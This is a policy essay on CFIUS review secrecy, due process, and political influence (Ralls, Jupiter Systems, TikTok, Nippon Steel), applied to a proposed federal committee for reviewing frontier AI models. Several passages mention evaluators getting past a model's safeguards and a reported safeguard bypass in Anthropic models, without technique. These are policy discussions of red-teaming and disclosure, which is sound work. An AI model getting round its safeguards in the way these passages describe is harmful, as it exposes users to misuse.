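In *Ralls Corp. v. CFIUS* (2014), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the government had violated Ralls's right to due process. Before taking away a company's property in this way, the government must notify the company, give it access to the unclassified evidence, and let it reply, though it can keep classified evidence secret. The court also rejected the argument that Ralls had given up these rights by completing the purchase without clearance.

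The ruling gave Ralls a right to a fair procedure, but no judge could review the President's findings or decide whether the wind farms were dangerous. A company can therefore win a proper chance to respond and still lose its investment.

CFIUS has since used what lawyers call due process letters, which describe its concerns and, where possible, the unclassified information behind them. Ralls and the government settled in 2015, and no court considered whether such letters were enough until a decade later.

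### The Jupiter Systems case

Jupiter Systems, a company of about 30 employees in Hayward, California, makes processors that combine video feeds on large wall displays. Every branch of the American military has bought its products. On February 28, 2020, the Chinese videoconferencing company Suirui bought Jupiter without telling CFIUS. The Wire China, a news outlet that covers Chinese business, reported a price of $7.5 million. One person familiar with the matter told its reporters that Suirui thought the deal was too small to justify a filing and that compliance might be too expensive.

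CFIUS learned of the deal four years later. According to the Department of Justice's *Complaint* (2026), officials requested a notice in March 2024 and received one in October. By December they had concluded that someone could compromise Jupiter's products to reach data or disable critical systems. They were also concerned about China Mobile, a state-owned company that held 8.9 percent of Suirui and had the right to appoint a director.

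CFIUS offered the companies a mitigation agreement. According to The Wire China, the agreement would have required Jupiter's top executives to be American citizens and independent auditors to check its cybersecurity, and it would have reduced Suirui's access to Jupiter's products and data. Jupiter would also have had to disclose its foreign ownership publicly. The companies turned it down. In January 2025 CFIUS rejected their notice because they had answered questions late, and the companies stopped engaging with the committee. Treasury opened a review on its own initiative in April and eventually decided no mitigation agreement would be enough.

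On July 8, 2025, President Trump ordered Suirui to sell Jupiter within 120 days. Finding a buyer was difficult, partly because Suirui also had to satisfy the Chinese government. According to court filings, Suirui rejected a proposal from the American company NanoLumens to buy Jupiter for less than $10.5 million. (NanoLumens told The Wire China that it had held only "limited exploratory discussions".) Jupiter's senior director of operations testified that Suirui did not expect Beijing to approve a sale to an American company.

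CFIUS extended the deadline twice, finally to February 3, 2026. On February 9, the Justice Department sued Suirui and Jupiter. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Department of Justice's First Lawsuit Enforcing a Presidential Order* (2026), the department described this as the first such suit under Section 721. The department also asked the court to appoint a receiver, an outsider who would run Jupiter under the court's direction during the case.

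The companies cited *Ralls* in their defense. They accepted that the court could not review the President's findings, but argued that CFIUS had given them only a summary of its evidence. The Justice Department replied that, by law, only the D.C. Circuit could hear that complaint, even when a company raised it as a defense.

On May 26, 2026, Judge Amir Ali rejected the department's argument about jurisdiction, so companies can raise a constitutional defense when the government tries to enforce an order. But he found that CFIUS's letters had disclosed its concerns and the unclassified evidence it relied on, and that the companies had been able to respond. He appointed the receiver, so Suirui lost control of Jupiter but still owned it.

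Freshfields' *Jupiter Out of Orbit* (2026) calls the ruling a significant win for CFIUS. The judge wanted more than the President's word that waiting would cause irreparable harm, but he did not require proof that Suirui had misused Jupiter's technology, because the danger came from what Suirui's control made possible. Freshfields concludes that arguing with officials about whether a risk exists usually turns into "shadowboxing with hypotheticals", and that companies do better to negotiate conditions. A newcomer would otherwise have to pay for this kind of practical knowledge.

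The ruling is preliminary, and the companies have appealed, so the D.C. Circuit may say more about summaries. An accurate summary can still leave out the detail a company needs to show that a source is mistaken, such as the date of a document or the name of a subsidiary.

The judge refused on June 3 to suspend the receivership, and two weeks later the receiver reported that Jupiter's cash would run out by mid-July. The Wire China's *Jupiter Systems Part II* (2026) reported on August 9 that Jupiter was close to bankruptcy. The company had recently had less than $1 million in the bank, and the only help it could find came from Suirui, which was still fighting the order. Enforcement might therefore end with the military losing the supplier that the government had set out to protect.

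### The case for secrecy

Supporters of CFIUS's secrecy have three good arguments. Companies are more candid if they trust officials to keep their answers private. Their filings contain trade secrets that competitors could use. Publication could also expose American intelligence sources and methods.

Jupiter's experience somewhat supports keeping negotiations confidential. In an October 2025 email, its director of operations told CFIUS that the Air Force had suspended purchases, citing the President's order. Freshfields argues that a private, orderly sale protects a business's value better than a public fight. But this is mainly a reason to keep talks private while they continue, and it doesn't justify keeping the outcome secret permanently.

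Secrecy also kept some of Jupiter's customers from learning about a security risk. CFIUS told the company on December 30, 2024, that the deal posed a security risk, but the President's order did not become public until more than six months later. The Defense Department has a seat on the committee and could have warned its own buyers, but a private operator of critical infrastructure that used Jupiter's processors had no similar way to find out.

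The lawsuit made public the concern about China Mobile, the proposed conditions and the dates of the failed negotiations. Classified material still stayed secret. When a lawyer asked in court whether there had been a breach through Jupiter's products, Sarah Oldham, a CFIUS official, declined to answer because answering would involve classified information. At least in this case, the government could explain its concerns without disclosing everything it knew, although it chose which evidence to put before the court.

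In August 2026 the D.C. Circuit partly overturned a Defense Department victory over a drone-maker that the department had listed as a Chinese military company under a different security law from the one governing CFIUS. Law360's *Drone-Maker Gets Partial Do-Over In Chinese Gov't Ties Suit* reports that the court found no publicly stated rationale for the department's decision. CFIUS is less exposed to such a ruling because courts cannot review the President's findings. An AI committee without that protection would probably have to explain its decisions better.

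### CFIUS's steps toward openness in 2026

CFIUS became more open about its methods in 2026, when it published the risk matrix, launched a new website and began offering consultations before companies file. Debevoise's *CFIUS Modernization* (2026) explains that a "Consult with Us" form in the committee's online filing system lets companies ask a general question or discuss a specific deal. Staff may help them work out whether the deal is covered or what concerns to expect. The answers are not binding, and CFIUS does not give advisory opinions.

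These steps should help newcomers most. A founder can now look up the usual kinds of risk and ask staff a question without first hiring a former official. The risk matrix also suggests that the committee sees little danger in describing its general approach, including sample conditions.

They do much less to create precedent. Two companies could ask the same question and get different answers, and neither would know. The matrix also doesn't show how often officials insist on a condition or when they agree to drop it. CFIUS could improve on this with little effort by publishing common questions and answers without names, as Treasury already does for the outbound investment rules. Debevoise reports that the committee has an internal "shot clock" to speed up decisions, but companies can't rely on it because it does not appear to be in any published rule.

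CFIUS keeps its decisions secret but publishes the rules it uses to make them. The August 2026 framework for frontier models remained unpublished, so most developers could not read even its rules.

### What an AI committee should keep secret

An AI committee would need to keep developers' filings strictly confidential. A thief could use a description of how a company guards its weights, and a competitor could copy its training methods. Officials should also keep the existence of a review private until the developer announces the model, because news of a filing could reveal a launch date.

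After a model is released, there is little reason to hide that it was reviewed. Customers will want to know whether the government examined the version they are using, and a public list of reviewed models would expose a developer that falsely claimed federal approval. A merger usually needs more discretion, since news of a CFIUS filing can move a share price or unsettle staff before the deal closes.

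Withholding evidence from the developer is harder to justify for AI than for investments. Much of the sensitive evidence in a CFIUS case concerns the buyer's links to a foreign government, while most of it in a model review would concern the developer's own product. A letter that said only "evaluators bypassed the safeguards" would be of little use to the developer. To repair the model or show that the test was unfair, the developer would need the evaluators' prompts, logs and tools. Congress should require disclosure at that level of detail instead of leaving courts to decide how much a summary must contain.

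Some evidence would still have to stay classified, such as a report that a terrorist group was looking for a particular capability. The government could tell the developer which capability caused concern without naming the group. Classified test questions are harder to handle, because a developer can't easily challenge a score without seeing what the model had to do. Congress could let a few of the developer's employees who have security clearances examine the test.

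*Ralls* might not protect every AI developer equally. The Ralls company already owned its wind farms when the President ordered it to sell. A developer ordered to shut down a hosted model already on the market would be in a similar position, because it has customers and contracts. A developer seeking permission for a first release might have a weaker claim, especially if a statute gave officials broad discretion to refuse. Developers should get notice and a chance to reply in both situations, and writing this into the statute is the safest way to ensure it. In an emergency, officials could act first and hold the hearing within days.

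### What other people need to know about a model

Most companies can get by without knowing why CFIUS cleared a competitor's merger. The result of a model review matters to more people, for different reasons:

- A hospital choosing a model needs to know which version officials tested and what weaknesses remain.
- Rival developers need to know the standard, so that they can meet it before they spend money on a launch.
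- Outside researchers need the test methods, so that they can look for mistakes and dangers that officials missed.

Researchers also need to know about failures. If the committee published only approvals, nobody outside the government could tell whether reviewers often found problems or passed everything. CFIUS publishes yearly totals of abandoned deals, but totals would be less useful for AI, where there might be only 20 reviews a year and each might involve a different danger.

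Removing names would not hide much, because only a few companies develop frontier models. The committee would do better to name the developer and withhold dangerous details. The Food and Drug Administration similarly publishes its reviewers' reports on the new drugs it approves, with trade secrets removed.

| What to publish | When | What to leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Test methods and the passing standard | Before developers have to meet it | The real test questions |
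| The version, the dates of the review and the dangers tested | On the day of release | Anything about the developer's unannounced models |
| Conditions that affect customers | On the day of release | How the developer protects its weights |
| Reasons for the decision | Within 30 days of release | Trade secrets and intelligence sources |
| Weaknesses found in the safeguards | After a repair, or after 90 days at most | Working instructions for an attack |
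| Reasons for a refusal | After a year, or once a comparable model is public | Details that would help someone steal or copy the model |

The 90-day limit follows a common practice in computer security. Researchers who find a flaw tell the software's maker first, then publish after a fixed period, even if the maker hasn't fixed it. The deadline gives the maker a reason to fix the flaw quickly.

Delaying publication works less well for open-weight models, because a detailed account of an attack would be as useful to a criminal after a year as on the first day. For these models, the committee should publish the result and the general type of weakness but withhold the technique for as long as it works.

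Publishing test scores carries some risk, because criminals could use a high hacking score to choose which model to try. But developers already announce such findings, as OpenAI did with Astra, so an official report would often reveal little new. The table allows a longer delay in publishing refusals because those models are unreleased, and news that a laboratory was holding a model too dangerous to sell could attract thieves.

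A public summary of Kestrel's case could report that evaluators got past the safeguards, without revealing how they did so. It could add that successful break-ins then rose from 2 to 12 out of 40, and that only vetted customers would have access until the developer fixed the problem. A hospital could use the summary to decide whether to wait, and a rival developer would learn that officials test models both with and without working safeguards.

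Officials who had made a mistake would be tempted to redact the evidence of it. Secrecy can also make favoritism harder to detect. Someone outside the committee, such as an inspector general with the necessary clearances, should check the redactions. Secrecy is at least as important in intelligence work, yet since 2015 the law has required the government to review significant opinions of the secret court that approves foreign intelligence surveillance, and to publish as much of them as it can.

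## Political influence on security reviews

A workable definition is that a security decision is politicized if electoral, personal or commercial aims led to a result that the security analysis would not have supported. Critics often call a decision political when they disagree with it, and this definition makes the charge more useful because evidence could disprove it. The test in each case is whether officials would have decided differently if the company had been in another state, had been on better terms with the President, or had not had a well-connected rival.

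Nobody can rerun a case to find out, so the evidence is indirect. Suspicion is reasonable when:

- politicians announce a result before the agencies finish their analysis;
- the conditions have little to do with the risk;
- similar cases end differently without a security reason;
- the result changes after an election although the facts have not.

Ordinary presidential policy can also look like politicization. A President may decide to trust Japanese investors more and Chinese investors less, and voters may have wanted that. Such a decision counts as policy if the President announces it in advance, applies it to everyone in the same position and can give a security reason. A broad reading of "national security" can look like politicization too. Anil Khurana of Georgetown University told Fortune (2025) that the term has expanded to include economic security. O'Melveny's *A New Paradigm for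 CFIUS* (2025) points out that the committee has no authority to apply an "economic security" test. But Section 721 directs officials to consider domestic production needed for defense, so an official who worries about steel capacity may be sincere. A broad reading becomes suspect when officials use it only in politically convenient cases.

### Dubai Ports World

In January 2006 CFIUS cleared Dubai Ports World, a company owned by the government of Dubai, to buy the British firm P&O, which ran terminals at six American ports. The committee finished its review in the first 30 days and did not open an investigation. When the deal became widely known in February, members of both parties in Congress objected, and President George W. Bush threatened to veto any bill to block it.

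The critics had some security arguments. A foreign government owned the buyer, and many in Congress thought the law required a full investigation of such deals. A Coast Guard document from the review mentioned intelligence gaps, although the Coast Guard said it had later resolved its concerns. But the terminals already had a foreign owner, and American agencies would have remained in charge of port security.

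Dubai Ports World itself asked for the longer investigation. On March 8, before officials could finish it, a House committee voted 62 to 2 to block the deal. The company announced the next day that it would give up the American terminals.

The deal's collapse probably fits the definition of politicization, because Congress acted in an election year without waiting for the analysis it had demanded. CFIUS's clearance of the deal does not fit it. Zaring, a legal scholar who studied the committee's approvals, argues that Congress plays a central role in policing foreign investment and that the executive's role is mild. The system can therefore be politicized even if the President never blocks a deal.

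### TikTok

In 2017 the Chinese company ByteDance bought Musical.ly, a video app based in Shanghai that had an office in California and many American users, and later merged it into TikTok. In August 2020 President Trump issued two orders. One used emergency powers to ban dealings with TikTok, and the other used Section 721 to require ByteDance to sell its American business within 90 days.

The security concern about TikTok was that the Chinese government could obtain data on Americans or influence what they saw. President Biden dropped the emergency order in 2021 but left the CFIUS order in place. In 2024 large majorities of both parties passed a separate law that required a sale, and the Supreme Court upheld it in January 2025 without a dissent. This agreement across parties and branches is good evidence that the concern was genuine.

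The handling of the TikTok case is harder to defend. In 2020 Trump said that the Treasury should receive a large part of the sale price, which would not have protected anyone's data. By the time he returned to office, he was crediting TikTok with helping him among young voters. He then put off enforcing the 2024 law several times, although it allowed only one extension of up to 90 days. In January 2026 a joint venture whose investors include Oracle and MGX took over the American app, and ByteDance kept just under 20 percent.

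Trump did not point to any new security analysis showing that the delays were safe, though his defenders could say that they kept a popular service running while a difficult sale went through. Takiguchi (2026) includes TikTok among "questionable presidential decisions" under CFIUS. That seems fair for the price demand and the delays, but less so for the original concern.

### Nippon Steel and U.S. Steel

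In December 2023 Nippon Steel of Japan agreed to buy U.S. Steel, which is based in Pennsylvania, a swing state. The steelworkers' union opposed the sale. In March 2024, long before CFIUS had finished its review, Biden said the company should stay American-owned. Trump and Kamala Harris also opposed the deal during their campaigns. The committee's members could not agree, and Biden blocked the purchase on January 3, 2025.

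The best security argument was that a foreign owner might close American mills that the military would need in a long war. However, Japan is a close ally, and press reports in the last days of 2024 said that Nippon had offered the government a veto over cuts in capacity.

In April 2025, Trump ordered a new review of the merger between Nippon Steel and U.S. Steel. His order of June 13 made lifting the ban conditional on a national security agreement (Friedman, McAllister and colleagues, 2025, *Nippon Steel and U.S. Steel Announce Finalized Merger Agreement*). The companies closed the deal five days later. They had promised to invest $11 billion by 2028 and to give the government a "golden share".

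Of the three cases, this one fits the definition best. Candidates took positions before the analysis was complete, and the result changed after the election even though the buyer and the mills were the same in January and June. The better terms may explain the reversal, and a new President can honestly weigh the same risk differently. Kirkland & Ellis warns against treating such an unusual case as a template.

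### What the golden share allows

The companies did not publish the security agreement, so its main terms come from their own statements and securities filings. The golden share lets the President:

- appoint one director;
- veto reductions in Nippon's promised investment;
- veto the transfer of production or jobs out of the United States;
- stop the company from relocating.

Bloomberg Government's *Trump's US Steel-Nippon Golden Share Complicates Labor Relations* (2025) calls the golden share's veto power perpetual and reports that the union still did not know key terms when the deal closed. The share pays no dividends, and later Presidents cannot sell it. In a memorandum published in the Federal Register in November 2025, Trump named a Commerce Department official to exercise some of the powers and used the right to appoint a director.

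The vetoes over production resemble the supply assurances in ordinary mitigation agreements, but it is less clear why the government needed a share to get them. Aaron Bartnick, who worked on investment reviews under Biden, told The Spokesman-Review that the governance rights might have been enough without the equity.

According to S&P Global, U.S. Steel's charter requires the written consent of Trump or a designee for as long as Trump is President. After that, PublicSource reports, the Treasury and Commerce departments take over the powers. The danger of losing steel capacity does not depend on who is President, so naming Trump has no obvious security purpose. Naming him may make little practical difference, because both departments answer to the President.

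In September 2025 U.S. Steel dropped a plan to stop processing steel at an Illinois plant. According to press reports, the Commerce Secretary had warned that Trump would use his golden-share veto. The administration's motive could have been to protect defense supplies or to protect jobs. A golden share in an AI developer would raise a more serious problem, because a President could use it to pressure a company whose product answers millions of people's political questions.

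### Faster reviews for allied investors

The America First Investment Policy of February 2025 promised a "fast track" for investors from allied countries who keep a verifiable distance from China and other adversaries, and called for tighter limits on Chinese investment in strategic industries. The same year, Treasury began its Known Investor Pilot Program, which collects investors' details before they have a deal to file. In *CFIUS annual report for 2025*, Reed Smith expects the program to favor trusted capital from countries such as Japan, but each deal must still pass the same legal test.

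The Justice Department, which usually leads on deals involving sensitive personal data, now asks for fewer conditions when no party has close ties to China. Covington's *Update on Current CFIUS Operations and Key Takeaways from 2025 Annual Report* (2026) reports that the department imposed conditions in only 14 percent of the cases it led in fiscal 2025, less than half its usual share. It attributes this partly to new leadership and perhaps to a separate set of data security rules. Supporters see lighter treatment of low-risk investors as a policy choice rather than politicization. They say it sets clearer priorities and frees officials to study harder cases.

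The law firm O'Melveny advises clients to ask whether the investor's country is negotiating a trade deal with the administration, and whether officials could use the CFIUS review as leverage. Its checklist also covers swing states, election years and unionized workers. In its report for 2025, CFIUS says Treasury worked with the Trade Representative to put investment security commitments into trade agreements for the first time. These commitments could improve security if they lead allies to screen Chinese buyers, but they also bring trade negotiators closer to the review process.

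*The politics of cross-border deals today*, by the consultancy FGS Global, reports a survey in which respondents increasingly saw CFIUS reviews as open to outside influence. Consultants and law firms earn money by advising on such risks, and an opinion survey cannot show that anyone got special treatment. Treasury could address much of the suspicion by publishing its criteria for fast-tracking known investors and the number it accepts from each country. Outsiders could then see if a country's investors lost their fast track during a tariff dispute.

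### What studies of CFIUS have found

Researchers have had to build their own lists of cases from company filings and news reports. None of the studies below directly tests whether elections or political connections change CFIUS's decisions.

*The Political Economy of Inward FDI Flows* (Tingley, Xu and colleagues) examined 569 attempts by Chinese companies to buy American businesses between 1999 and 2014. Politicians or officials objected to about one in ten. Objections were more common when the target's industry was security-sensitive, but also when it had high unemployment. The estimated chance of opposition was 8 percent in a fairly healthy industry and 14 percent in a fairly distressed one. Opposition was also more likely when American companies had more trouble completing takeovers in the same industry in China.

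These results suggest that politicians often use security arguments to express economic complaints. But Tingley and colleagues measured opposition, not what CFIUS decided. They also could not observe deals that Chinese companies never attempted because they expected trouble.

Connell and Huang, in *An Empirical Analysis of CFIUS*, studied the outcomes of 76 reviewed deals. They found no sign that the committee discriminated against particular countries, and the risk of espionage was the best predictor that a deal would fail. They measured that risk by the number of American espionage cases connected with the buyer's country. This number was the same for every buyer from a country, so it could hide bias against that country as well as reveal a real danger. Some of their models used only 30 deals, and they counted every deal that collapsed during or after a review as a CFIUS rejection.

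Connell and Huang also studied share prices around five blocked deals and found gains worth billions of dollars for American companies. Such gains give competitors a reason to lobby, though they do not show that anyone blocked a deal for profit. Sometimes the target has a reason to lobby too. *Securing the Nation or Entrenching the Board* (Westbrook, 2019) discusses the chipmaker Qualcomm, whose board asked CFIUS to examine Broadcom's hostile bid in 2018. The President blocked the bid. The government said it feared that Broadcom would cut research and let Chinese companies lead in mobile networks, so the board's commercial aim may have coincided with a real security concern.

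Li assembled 700 CFIUS cases from 2000 to 2023 for *Technological Interdependence and National Security-Related Investment Restrictions*. Companies that controlled key technologies were 48 percent more likely to face a review than less central ones, as one would expect from a committee concerned with security. But most companies file voluntarily, so the figure partly reflects their lawyers' caution. It also does not show how the reviews ended.

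Treasury could run a better test with its confidential files. Researchers with security clearances would compare deals with similar threat assessments and check whether those in swing states or with a politically connected rival got harsher terms.

Open political fights are rare. Presidents made nine decisions from 2016 to 2025, about one for every 250 notices. CFIUS does not name the nine cases, but they can be matched with public orders, and *A Controlling Interest* (Pandya, 2026) lists most of these orders. Seven cases seem to have involved buyers with Chinese owners. The other two buyers were Broadcom, then based in Singapore, and Nippon Steel, and in both cases there is a serious claim of commercial or electoral influence.

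The small number of orders is reassuring for routine cases. The White House probably won't hear about a French company buying an Ohio pump maker. But the count misses political pressure that works without an order, as it did on Dubai Ports World. Tingley and colleagues give another example, in which the Chinese appliance maker Haier dropped its 2005 bid for Maytag to avoid a political fight, although they saw no security risk in the deal. Cases involving frontier models will rarely be routine. An AI committee might have 20 cases a year, nearly all involving famous companies, so its caseload would look more like the nine decisions than the other notices.

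### Whether the June 2026 order punished Anthropic

Some critics suspect that the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 to punish Anthropic. In March, the Pentagon had labeled the company a supply chain risk after Anthropic sought limits on how the military could use its models. According to Rasser, a senior Pentagon official had also publicly insulted Anthropic's chief executive, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had said that companies using Anthropic's models could no longer do business with the Pentagon.

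The government cited national security. According to the Brennan Center, officials apparently acted on another company's warning that foreign adversaries could exploit a gap in the safeguards. Anthropic says the order contained no specific details of the concern.

Several facts support the suspicion. The two sides were already in a bitter dispute, and officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply. If Anthropic is right that weaker models could do the same things, the government treated similar products differently. Officials might answer that the same bypass is more dangerous in a stronger model, but they have published no evidence of this.

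Other facts suggest that the order was a hurried response to a warning. The report came from Amazon, which competes with Anthropic but has also invested billions of dollars in it. The bypass was real enough for Anthropic to add a new filter. Commerce lifted the order after 18 days, although the Pentagon's dispute with the company continued. While the order was in force, White House officials also asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. This suggests that they were not worried only about Anthropic, though OpenAI received a request rather than an order.

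The public record establishes this sequence of events and the hostility, but not the motive, so retaliation is possible but unproven. Better evidence would include Amazon's report, any tests that officials ran before June 12, and messages between the Pentagon and Commerce. Legion LegalTech's lawsuit ended too soon to bring out such documents.

The Center for American Progress also worries about what officials could do in secret under the August framework. They might give the Republican National Committee early access to a new model as a "trusted partner" but refuse the Democratic National Committee, or delay a company's model because the President's family has invested in a competitor. Both cases are hypothetical, but outsiders would have trouble detecting either.

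### Whether a formal process would help

Rasser argues that even a justified order needs a structured process, because results otherwise depend on "which chief executive has which secretary's cell phone number". His argument does not rely on the claim of retaliation. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a 2026 opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, similarly complains that the country has no neutral way to settle such a dispute.

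The history of CFIUS only partly supports Rasser. The committee had decades of experience, legal deadlines and career staff when it reviewed the U.S. Steel case, but politics probably still affected the result. A formal process cannot stop a President who has the final decision from deciding a case to help win Pennsylvania. The process did give Nippon months to make its case and a dated order to challenge in court, and it seems to keep politics out of most routine cases.

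A new process can also create new opportunities for abuse. Commerce used a power of uncertain legality once, in June, while a licensing agency would have leverage over every major release. Rasser's argument is therefore strongest for an agency that has narrow powers and replaces informal orders. If Commerce could still use export controls in the same way, a company with the right contacts could bypass the new agency.

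### Which safeguards would make a difference

Written findings make it harder for officials to invent a reason for a decision afterward. If written findings had been required in June, officials would have had to explain why they restricted Fable 5 but not comparable models. A skilled lawyer can still write a plausible justification for a decision made on other grounds, so the agency should record its analysis before the Secretary or the President chooses a remedy. An inspector general could then compare the remedy with the analysis.

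Time limits make it harder for officials to delay a decision until it is politically convenient, but only if the limits are firm. In September 2024 CFIUS let Nippon Steel withdraw and refile its notice, which moved the decision past the presidential election. Trump later ignored the limit on extensions in the TikTok law. Rasser proposes that orders lapse when officials miss a deadline, which would make the deadline much harder to evade than one with no consequence.

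Fixed terms would protect the people who run the tests. The Commerce Secretary can now dismiss CAISI's leaders, so they might hesitate to report that a model the White House dislikes is safe. Courts might not uphold this protection, because the Supreme Court has narrowed Congress's power to shield officials from dismissal. Fixed terms also would not have changed the outcome for U.S. Steel or TikTok, because the President made those decisions.

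When a separate analyst assesses the threat, as the Director of National Intelligence does in CFIUS cases, others can judge the decision against that analysis. If the analyst finds little danger and the President bans the model anyway, the President needs another reason for the ban. This check works only if someone outside the administration sees both the analysis and the decision.

Reports to Congress can meet that need. When CFIUS recommends that the President block a deal, it must tell Congress in the classified version of its annual report, and members can request a briefing. But Congress can also apply the pressure itself, as it did in the Dubai Ports World case. Reports should therefore go to a few committees soon after a decision, and legislators should have no role while a case is open. A yearly report would be too slow for AI, since an 18-day shutdown could end many months before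 legislators read about it.

Court review is the only one of these safeguards that could overturn a decision, and CFIUS is subject to little of it. *A Tale of Two Statutes*, a note in the Columbia Law Review, models its proposed CFIUS reforms on the accountability safeguards it finds at three stages of the law on emergency economic powers. In 2020 federal judges stopped the government from enforcing a ban on TikTok under that law, but the companies' challenge to the CFIUS order never produced a ruling. Nippon Steel and U.S. Steel also sued, alleging that Biden had blocked their deal for political reasons, but their case ended without a decision on that claim after Trump approved the purchase.

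Judges are generally better at deciding whether an official had legal authority and followed the rules than at uncovering hidden motives, and they can rule only if someone sues. Bauerle Danzman (2025) found that when politicians presented investment rules as a matter of national security, companies tended to withdraw from the debate or lobby quietly. AI developers that hope for federal contracts may be just as reluctant to sue. Congress could make lawsuits easier by letting customers challenge an order, as Legion tried to do, and by letting courts rule on an order after it expires. Officials would then know that they could not avoid justifying a restriction by lifting it after 18 days.
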